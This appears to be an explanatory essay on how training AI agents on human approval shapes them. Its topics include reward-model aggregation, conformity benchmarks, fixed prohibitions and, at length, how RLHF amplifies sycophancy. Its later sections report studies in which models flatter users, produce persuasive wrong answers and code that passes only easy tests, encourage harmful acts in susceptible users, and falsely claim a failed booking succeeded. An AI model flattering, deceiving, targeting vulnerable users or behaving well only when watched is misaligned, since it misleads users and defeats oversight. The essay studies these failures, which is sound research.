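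Suppose a phone rings in the reading room. The robot can ignore it, whisper a reminder to the owner or sound an alarm. Sixty readers would rather it ignored the phone, and forty want it to do something:

| | Ignore | Whisper | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each of the 60 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to each of the 40 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Borda count | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

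Most readers prefer ignoring the phone to either alternative, and ignoring it also has the highest average value. Yet the reward model scores whispering highest, because everybody prefers a whisper to the alarm. If the developers leave the alarm out of the comparisons, ignoring the phone wins by 60 to 40. Whispering may be a reasonable compromise, but the developers didn't choose it, and they may never notice that including the alarm, which nobody ranked first, decided the result.

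With only two options, the Borda count is a majority vote. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example, a company trains a chatbot on feedback from school students applying to college. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid scheme for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This saves the majority a little reading but deprives some poorer students of information they need to afford college.

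The Borda count generally ranks options by their average value when hidden context affects every option in the same way. It goes wrong when some options divide people more than others. More comparisons won't help, because a person who prefers A to B hasn't said by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone. A model fitted to numerical ratings could recover them if the ratings were honest, but people could then gain influence by exaggerating. The researchers also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

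People can also gain influence by misreporting their comparisons. If 21 of the 60 readers who want the robot to ignore the phone falsely claim to prefer the alarm to a whisper, the Borda count for whispering falls to 0.595 and ignoring the phone wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the model predict a range of scores for each option, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested this on a set of comparisons in which half the judgements were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without labelling which were which. One version of the model detected that the data mixed two standards. The content of the answers accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89 per cent for the helpfulness data alone and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data alone.

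The researchers then scored each answer at the first percentile of its range. An ordinary reward model rated the harmful answer higher on 25.1 per cent of jailbreak prompts. Their best version cut this to 13.4 per cent, but was two points less accurate at identifying the more helpful answer to harmless questions. Without the pessimistic scoring, the same version rated the harmful answer higher 32.1 per cent of the time, so the improvement came from treating disagreement as a warning. In a library, though, the same scoring would give a few hostile readers a near-veto over whom the robot serves.

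### Local and general norms

Developers can also survey a community before the robot arrives, which gives quiet people a chance to answer. Khan, Streater and colleagues (2013) did this in *Learning social calculus with genetic programing*, for a scenario in which a robot accompanies soldiers on a peacekeeping mission. Their *social calculus* uses formulas called *action-impact functions* to estimate how much an action in a given setting raises or lowers each social value that a particular culture recognises. The researchers surveyed people immersed in the culture (Pakistanis, according to Janhonen) about a limited number of cases. They then used genetic programming, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best-fitting formulas, to find functions that matched the answers.

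The model keeps the values separate. Khan, Bhatia and Bölöni (2012) describe an earlier version in *Soldiers, robots and local population* and argue that people can't always convert one value directly into another. They checked the model's predictions against the judgements of a large group of observers who knew the culture, then used it to compare long-term strategies for maintaining security and winning the population's trust. With separate scores, a commander could see that searching a market stall improves security but harms the stallholder's dignity, which a single approval score would hide.

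A later model, from *Towards a computational model of social norms* (Bölöni, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018), also distinguishes among a person's own view of an action, their peers' view and the public's. The soldiers may approve of the search while the crowd finds it insulting. Separating these views makes the choice of whose judgement counts explicit, but someone still has to make that choice.

A survey like this is most useful if people who share a culture judge actions alike. Bhatia (2016) tested this conjecture in *Quantitative Framework For Social Cultural Interactions* by having participants score emotionally charged scenes, some of which included a robot. If people within a culture disagree, the average answer may match almost nobody's view. Janhonen also objects that nobody can survey every value in every situation, so he prefers live reactions.

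Live reactions bring their own difficulty. If the robot follows only local reactions, each regular has a great deal of power over it. If it follows a global average, readers may see it as an outsider imposing foreign values, as Janhonen puts it. Developers could start the robot with the general norm and let local evidence gradually change it:

estimate = (k × general rating + n × local average) / (k + n)

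Here n is the number of local ratings, and k is the number of local ratings that carry as much weight as the general norm. Suppose people across the country rate chatting in a library at 2 out of 9, the regulars at this library rate it at 7, and k is 20. After five local ratings the robot's estimate is 3, and after 80 it is 6. That seems right for chatting, where mistakes do little harm. For norms about whom the robot may refuse to help, developers could set k so high that the regulars' ratings would hardly change the estimate.

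### How much disapproval should stop an action

Janhonen thinks that if an agent has no time to reason, the disapproval it expects from people outside the situation should override pressure from one person within it. A reader who asks the library robot for another reader's borrowing record may frown when it refuses, but the public would presumably disapprove if it complied. The rule is less convincing when the one person has the most at stake. For example, a reader who is hard of hearing may need the robot to speak up, even if other people in the room disapprove.

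Ordinary decision theory offers a way to set the tolerance level that Janhonen leaves open. If the robot carries on and the objection was justified, it does harm. If it stops and the objection was unjustified, it loses the benefit of the action. It should therefore stop when

P(objection is justified) > cost of stopping needlessly / (cost of stopping needlessly + harm of carrying on wrongly)

If the robot is moving a chair, and a needless stop does 1 unit of harm while moving the chair wrongly does 4, the threshold for stopping is 20 per cent. A single flag from the detector described earlier meant a 37 per cent chance of real disapproval, so the robot should stop if at least 55 per cent of that disapproval is justified. If the robot is clearing a blocked fire exit, and a needless stop does 50 units of harm while a wrongful clearance does 1, the threshold is 98 per cent, and a few scowls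 from the readers sitting there shouldn't stop it. The calculation shows why a customer-service agent and a peacekeeping robot need different thresholds, but developers still have to estimate the harms in numbers.

### Conformity in language models

An agent built on a language model may conform to a group even if nobody has trained it to minimise disapproval. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer, and the participants conformed about a third of the time. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced BenchForm, a similar test in which a language model answers reasoning questions alongside other agents.

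BenchForm has five protocols. In the first, the model answers alone. In the second and third, it sees the other agents agree on the right answer and on a wrong one, respectively. In the last two, the group was either right about earlier questions and is now wrong, or was wrong before and is now right. The researchers measured how often models changed their answers to match the group and how often they stayed independent. They found that models do conform, and that the size of the majority and the length of the interaction affect conformity. They also tried to reduce conformity by giving the model a different persona or asking it to reflect on its answer. In their ethics statement, they warn that someone could misuse the benchmark to design systems more prone to groupthink.

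Changing one's answer to match a group is sometimes reasonable, because other people's answers are evidence. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers and is right 80 per cent of the time on its own. Three other agents, each right 70 per cent of the time, all pick the other answer. If their errors are independent, the odds that the model is right are:

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.7)³ ≈ 0.31

That is a probability of about 24 per cent, so the model should switch. But if the other three are copies of one system and always make the same mistakes, they provide only one agent's worth of evidence:

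(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 1.7

The model is then about 63 per cent likely to be right and should keep its answer. An agent that responds to evidence will behave differently in the two cases, while one that simply follows the majority will change its answer in both. A good test would therefore keep the size of the majority fixed and vary how independent its members are.

BenchForm's group histories are useful because a group that has been right before deserves some trust, so a model that follows it into a mistake is not being very foolish. Wynn and colleagues' newcomers are harder to defend because they copied habits that only one member had.

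Language models can also create conventions together. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli formed groups of 24 to 200 agents and repeatedly paired them at random within each group. Each agent in a pair chose a name from a shared list, and both were rewarded if their names matched and penalized if they didn't. An agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a single name. Groups could also develop a strong bias towards certain names even when the individual agents had none.

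The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the group switched to that name. This shows that an agent that follows the majority can end up following a few members who never switch. It doesn't show that a minority could get agents to abandon a norm they had good reasons to keep, because the names were arbitrary and the majority had no reason to resist.

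### Reasons to conform

*A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* notes that conformity reduces friction and helps people coordinate. Which side of the desk readers queue on hardly matters, as long as the robot queues there too. A norm may also have a purpose the robot can't see. For example, a ban on pens near the atlases looks arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know that an ink stain prompted it.

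Another reason to conform is specific to software. Developers may install the same agent in a thousand libraries, so if it acts on its own mistaken moral conviction, it will make the same mistake in all of them. An agent that follows local norms will make different mistakes in different places, and the people affected by each mistake can correct it. Conformity is a sensible starting point for an agent whose moral judgement people have little reason to trust.

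### Reasons not to conform

People follow norms because others expect them to, which doesn't make the norms good. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* makes this point to argue against relying on norms uncritically, using the example of wearing black at a funeral. That norm is harmless, but some norms do harm. Suppose the regulars scowl whenever a homeless man sits down to read. A robot that minimises disapproval will learn to steer him out of the room. Correcting for loudness doesn't help if most regulars share the prejudice. Weighting by stake would help, since he has much more to lose than they do, but he may have learned that complaining gets him thrown out, in which case the robot would detect only the regulars' disapproval.

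Consulting a wider audience doesn't always help. Janhonen points out that people around the world may agree most about things like physical attractiveness, which should not influence whom the robot serves first. He suggests that disapproval expressed as disgust deserves more scrutiny than a plain negative judgement. That might help in the homeless man's case, if the robot could tell disgust from other disapproval.

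A few users can also take control of an agent that is sensitive to approval. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within about a day of launch after users got it to post racist messages. Manipulation can also be subtler. In one of Bhatia's case studies, a crooked seller exploits social conventions and the public's perception of the scene to get clients to complete a purchase even though they know he is cheating them. A simulated seller also found the best strategy by reinforcement learning. Anyone who can stage such a scene can manipulate a robot that tries to avoid public disapproval in the same way.

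The last objection is that conforming agents could slow moral change. Reformers usually begin as a minority that others disapprove of, and an agent that echoes the majority adds to the pressure on them. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which the tipping point was 25 per cent. At that threshold, a community of 60 people would switch conventions once 15 of them had adopted a new one. If 40 agents that uphold the old convention joined the community and the same threshold applied, the reformers would need 25 people, or 42 per cent of the humans. The threshold might well be different with agents involved, but the direction of the effect is worrying. Janhonen accepts that making agents depend on human approval could limit moral progress.

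### Fixed prohibitions

One remedy is to add rules that disapproval cannot change. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines such rules with social norms learned from records of human behaviour. The rules define which actions are permitted in each situation. If the agent chooses any other action, the system carries out the closest permitted one instead. The agent can break a social norm, but doing so lowers its *reputation*, a number between 0 and 1 that affects its rewards.

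When actions vary continuously, as speed does, the system scores each one by how far it is from the nearest acceptable action:

alignment = max((τ − distance) / τ, 0)

The tolerance τ is the distance at which the score reaches zero. If the norm is to pass readers at no more than 1 metre per second and τ is 0.5, passing at 1.2 metres per second scores 0.6, and passing at 1.5 or more scores 0. The system calculates one score for the rules and another for the social norms. If the lower score is below the agent's current reputation, the reputation immediately falls to that score.

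Good behaviour then restores the reputation, slowly at first and faster later. A second setting, α, controls the speed. An agent whose reputation has dropped to 0 needs 4 acceptable steps to recover fully when α is 10, and 45 when α is 0.1. Until then, positive rewards shrink in proportion to its reputation, and penalties can be up to twice as large.

In a small grid world, Varys and colleagues gave an agent 100 points for reaching a goal and took away 1 point per step. The social norm was to keep off the lawn. A shortcut across the grass was worth about 86 points when forgiveness was fast (α = 10) but only 15 when it was slow (α = 5), because the agent's reputation hadn't recovered by the time it reached the goal. Slower forgiveness therefore makes violations less attractive, but an agent that plans ahead might still save its violations for times when no large reward is due.

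A fixed rule requiring the robot to serve every reader would help the homeless man, because the regulars' scowls couldn't override it, however many there were. But the robot's reputation would still suffer each time it broke the social norm to obey the rule, so it could earn more reward by finding work at the other end of the building whenever he came in. Developers could prevent this by not penalising the robot for breaking a social norm when the rules leave it no alternative.

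Fixed rules cover only what developers thought of, and they can go out of date, as the landowner's claim to the air above his land did. Janhonen thinks there might be a case for lifting them once an agent has been successfully socialised, since violence could occasionally prevent something worse. That seems risky, because an agent that has learned to behave well only when observed would look just as well socialised. Prohibitions work best when they are few and cover serious harms that developers can describe clearly.

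### Tolerance thresholds and referral to a person

A tolerance threshold protects the robot from false alarms and from a single angry reader, but not from a prejudiced majority, which can produce enough disapproval to pass any threshold that still lets ordinary objections through. Raising the threshold further would make the robot ignore a lone reader with a good reason to object. Janhonen suggests different thresholds for acting and for doing nothing. This would help in an emergency, when standing still to avoid disapproval may be the worst choice.

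He also suggests that an agent could initially pass difficult decisions to a human, and start deliberating only when the reactions it detects conflict with each other or with the norms it has internalised. A wide range of scores in Siththaranjan and colleagues' method could be a similar trigger, since it means that people disagree. But a person can handle only a limited number of referrals. The detector in the earlier example raised 215 flags in 1,000 interactions, most of them false. A librarian who had to review them all would have little time for other work, and would probably start approving whatever the robot proposed.

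Referring decisions to a human only when people disagree also fails if everybody the robot can hear agrees. If the regulars all want the homeless man gone and he says nothing, the robot detects no disagreement. Developers could instead list the kinds of decision that always go to a human, such as refusing somebody service, however little disapproval the robot expects. This would keep referrals down and catch cases where the people affected stay silent. But the librarian may share the regulars' prejudice, so the man would also need a way to appeal to somebody outside the library.

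## How training on approval produces flattery and manipulation

Even when developers have settled whose approval counts, an agent can get that approval without deserving it. It can flatter people by telling them what they want to hear. It can deceive them about its work, as the library robot does when it puts a torn atlas back on the shelf. It can also change people so that they approve of something they would once have rejected. Researchers have studied flattery, which takes the least skill, more than the other two.

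### How a slight preference grows

Developers commonly train chatbots against a reward model fitted to people's comparisons, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Without some restraint, the chatbot might drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, and training maximises

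average reward − β × distance from the starting policy

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The setting β is the price of moving. The policy that does best under this rule has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose that 5 per cent of the library robot's answers flatter the reader, for instance by calling her question brilliant, and that the reward model scores these answers 0.5 higher than the rest. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the weight of each flattering answer by e¹, or about 2.72, and their share becomes

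(0.05 × 2.72) / (0.05 × 2.72 + 0.95) ≈ 12.5%

With β at 0.1, the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148, and the share rises to about 89 per cent. The raters' taste is the same in both calculations, and only the penalty for moving away from the original model has changed.

A reward gap of 0.5 reflects only a modest preference for flattery. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it means raters choose the flattering answer over an equally good plain one 62 per cent of the time. If they choose it only 56 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.24, and the share of flattering answers still rises to 8 per cent with β at 0.5 and to 37 per cent with β at 0.1.

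Developers can get a similar effect without further training by having the model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. If each answer has a 5% chance of being flattering and flattering answers always score highest, the best of 16 answers will be flattering about 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this growth happens in general. (They define β the other way up, so that a larger value means stronger optimisation.) If p is the share of flattering answers before training and an answer's weight is exp(reward/β), then

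change in share = p × (1 − p) × (average weight of flattering answers − average weight of the others) / average weight of all answers

In the first example, the rise is 0.05 × 0.95 × 1.72 / 1.086, or 7.5 percentage points, from 5 to 12.5 per cent. If a model hardly ever agrees with a mistake, p × (1 − p) is close to zero and the rise is small, because training has few flattering answers to reinforce.

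The formula compares average weights, and the type of answer with the lower average reward can have the higher average weight. Suppose every plain answer gets a reward of 0.5, while nine in ten flattering answers are clumsy and get 0, and the tenth is charming and gets 2. Flattery's average reward is only 0.2. With β at 2, training slightly reduces flattery's share of answers, from 5 to 4.6 per cent. With β at 0.5, the charming answers get enough weight to raise that share from 5 to 11 per cent. A developer who tried the gentler training (β = 2) first and saw flattery fall could easily conclude, wrongly, that stronger training would reduce it further.

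Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the raters. The gap can come only from comparisons between an answer that agrees with a mistaken user and one that corrects her. For each such pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer agreement, then average over the pairs. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model scores agreement higher on average exactly when this figure is positive. The figure can be negative even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if they prefer it 55 per cent of the time in nine pairs but only 5 per cent of the time in a tenth, the average is negative and the reward model learns to favour correction.

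These proofs assume unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the ideal form. Real training meets neither condition, so the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

### Whether raters prefer agreement

The early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants of the time from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, they often apologised, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. One assistant could correctly name John Donne as the author of a poem, but discussed it as Sylvia Plath's once the user had attributed it to her.

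To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a public set of Anthropic's training data. They used GPT-4 to label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected raters' choices when the others were equal. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though they also favoured truthful answers. No single feature shifted the choice by more than about six percentage points, so with other features equal, raters chose the answer that agreed with the user at most about 56 per cent of the time, the figure in the example above.

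A further test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error higher still, but on the hardest misconceptions it rated the flattering answer above the explained correction 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access were also less reliable on harder misconceptions. They were judging answers to somebody else's question, so they had no belief of their own to protect, and some may simply have been persuaded.

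Sharma and colleagues found that optimisation sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model came to give more biased feedback and to repeat users' mistakes more often. When the researchers instead picked the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the selected answers repeated users' mistakes less often and changed less often to suit the user. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed. These mixed results fit the later theory, in which optimisation can raise or lower sycophancy depending on how the reward lines up with a particular model's answers.

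Shapira and colleagues tested that prediction. They took questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief, and for each one generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. A chatbot trained on these reward models would therefore still learn to agree with many mistakes.

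A newer analysis casts more doubt on how much raters contribute to flattery. Agreement is often the right response, as when a reader remarks that old atlases tear easily. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore asked whether raters prefer agreement when it is *unwarranted*. They scored answers in three public sets of comparisons with an automatic grader that also judged whether the user's claim was valid. In the set that Sharma and colleagues had used, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent of the time, and the rest were ties. The margin was similar in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and nearly vanished in Community Alignment, a set with annotators from five countries.

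Raters' preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the margin in favour of agreement varied widely, from 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena to 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These results weaken the claim that people reward flattery indiscriminately. Raters' preferences could still produce flattery, because a reward model trained on many endorsements of valid claims may learn that agreement is good in general and favour agreement with invalid claims too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a model on the three datasets to check it.

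Part of the difference may come from who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery will be worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because they may hold a misconception and reward the answer that matches it. Chatbot Arena collects ratings this way, and its large margin on mistaken moral claims is consistent with the conjecture. But the datasets differ in many other ways, including the questions people asked.

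Replacing the human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to show either each quality or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained towards the 20 chosen qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for their opposites. The gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. The researchers had picked qualities that were likely to have this effect. Among 20 qualities chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

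### Warmth

People may also reward qualities that lead to flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested this for warmth. They had the chatbot answers in 1,617 real conversations rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content, then trained five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, to imitate them. This training used no raters or reward model.

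The warm models' error rates were higher than the originals' by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 4.9 on trivia, and 7.4 on average across four tests. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above that average. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user's message expressed sadness. A chatbot trained this way would be least reliable with somebody who is both upset and mistaken, such as a user who is frightened by a symptom and has already decided what it means.

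The warm models still did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop in the smallest model, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Two models trained on the same conversations in a *cold* style did roughly as well as the originals or better. Warmth itself therefore seems to be responsible for the decline, perhaps because people who write warmly also tend to soften the truth, and the models learned both habits. If raters like warmth, as seems likely, a reward model could increase flattery even if no rater ever preferred a false answer.

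### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of flattery in a deployed chatbot began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published two accounts of what happened.

The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), reported that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had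 weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably added to the sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights of these signals, but invented numbers can illustrate the explanation. Suppose the main signal scores flattery 0.3 below a plain answer and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 above. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, flattery scores 0.14 lower overall, and with β at 0.1 its share falls from 5 to about 1 per cent. If the two signals have equal weight, flattery scores 0.1 higher and its share rises to 12.5 per cent, even though neither signal has changed and each may look reasonable alone.

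OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

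The A/B tests were very unlikely to reveal the problem because they measured whether users liked the answers, which the thumbs signal also rewarded. A model that had learned to please users would do well on both. Only the expert testers provided a judgement independent of user approval, and OpenAI gave it less weight because it was subjective. But this is OpenAI's account of its own failure, and the company presented the causes as an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal while keeping the other changes.

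### Wrong answers that look right

Users can often tell when an answer is flattering, even if it is false, but deception is harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested with real people whether ordinary training on approval makes a model's mistakes more convincing.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the programming task, a second model wrote code. The researchers had noticed that people check code with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to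 judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether the work came from before or after training, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
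| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the last two columns using only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, picked out passages that seemed to support its choice, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that people found hard to follow, so they relied on simple tests, which the code passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3 per cent of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness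 doesn't explain their mistakes.

The programming result is less surprising than the reading one, because rewarding code for passing two easy tests encourages code that passes only easy tests. The reading result is more troubling, since votes like those from Chatbot Arena are a common source of training data. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the approval signal was the cause. Both models were small, and the readers might have caught more errors if they had been given more than three minutes.

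Nothing in the experiment requires the model to intend to mislead. Training kept whatever arguments people accepted, and some were false but persuasive.

Competition for approval can add to the pressure to manipulate. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences as sellers, election candidates and social media users. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. A 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more. The models did this despite instructions to be truthful. Language models played the audiences, and the figures are relative increases, so the largest may reflect a low starting point. Still, the experiment suggests that a company might keep a misleading model because it would otherwise lose its audience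 to rivals.

### Singling out susceptible users

Even if most users dislike being flattered or misled, their disapproval may not protect everyone, because the amplification formula applies separately to each prompt. If 98 users in 100 punish flattery and two reward it, a robot that can tell the two groups apart can learn to flatter only the two.

Suppose flattery earns 0.5 extra from the two readers and loses 0.5 with the other 98, and β is 0.1. After training, the robot flatters the two readers 89 per cent of the time and the others 0.04 per cent. Across the whole library, flattery falls from 5 to 1.8 per cent. Someone who checked a random sample of answers would conclude that training had made the robot more honest.

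In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in simulation. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as start taking drugs again, and gave good ratings if it encouraged them. Before this training, the model almost never encouraged them. When all the users rated this way, the chatbot learned within a few rounds of training to encourage violence, theft and drug use.

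The researchers then made only some of the users susceptible and had the rest reward sound advice. Even when just 2 per cent were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. The background information described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to spot. But the result held in a version that didn't call them gullible. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became much more harmful after training on user feedback.

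In a different setting, a booking assistant ran into an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out conversations that a second model judged harmful, the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is closer to manipulation than to lying, because everything the assistant said could be true.

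Williams and colleagues also let one of the trained therapy models write out its reasoning before it answered. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice as in the user's interest, sometimes by misreading the situation. This is weak evidence about its motives, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But it suggests that an agent trained on approval could do harm while sincerely reporting good intentions, if a model can be sincere at all.

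The study's main weakness is that no real person took part. The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward harmful answers, and nobody knows how common such users are or how easily a model could identify them. The 2 per cent result makes their frequency matter less, because the minority can be very small.

Chatbots with a memory can draw on much more information about their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph about a fictional user, followed by a message that fit the description. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points. It rose in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, while a paragraph about somebody else made little difference. OpenAI had also noticed that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

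Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0 per cent of messages from users who seemed very open to it. These differences show that current models adjust their agreement to the person, but not that anyone trained them to pick out susceptible users.

### What flattery does to people

Two experiments suggest that people often fail to notice and discount flattery, so an agent that flatters them may change their standards. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done. The models did so about 50 per cent more often than people. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Voters had judged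 that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models on average told 51 per cent of them that they were not at fault. Reddit voters aren't a moral authority, but they are unlikely to have been mistaken about half the cases.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a reply that affirmed what they had done or one that sided with the voters. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either an affirming or a non-affirming chatbot over eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, people who used the affirming chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who used the other one, and they were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the imagined dispute.

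In both experiments, people also rated the affirming answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who followed these ratings would choose the model that did more damage to users' relationships. The affirming chatbot also mentioned the other person in the dispute less often, which may partly explain the damage. The experiments only compared two chatbots, so they don't show how either compares with talking to nobody. They also measured what people said they would do, and a half-point change on a questionnaire may not mean many fewer apologies.

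A chatbot may not need praise to mislead a user. Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that an agreeable chatbot can mislead a perfectly rational user just by choosing examples that fit what she already believes. For example, suppose she is trying to discover a rule about sets of three numbers and has seen 2-4-6. She thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers that go up by two" or "any even numbers". The chatbot knows that she favours the first, so it offers 8-10-12.

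If she assumes that the chatbot picked this set at random from all those that obey the rule, it counts as evidence for the narrower rule, because fewer sets obey it. Suppose each such set is ten times as likely under the narrower rule. Two examples then raise her confidence from 50 per cent to

(0.5 × 10²) / (0.5 × 10² + 0.5) ≈ 99%

But the chatbot would have offered the same examples whichever rule was true, so they are no evidence for her guess. A user who knew how it chose them would stay at 50 per cent. Batista and Griffiths prove that users who don't know this would, on average, get no closer to the truth, although each would grow surer of her initial guess.

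In a test of this idea, 557 people worked on this puzzle with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even. When the chatbot offered random sets of even numbers, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule. Only 5.9 per cent found it with the ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions about how to choose examples, and 8.4 per cent found it when the chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses. The ordinary chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as an openly sycophantic one.

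A version instructed to praise participants and make them feel clever did no worse than the ordinary one, with 11.8 per cent finding the rule. This suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the compliments. But deliberately contradicting people's guesses raised the figure only to 14.1 per cent, not significantly better than confirming them. The random sets may therefore have helped as much through their variety as through their lack of bias.

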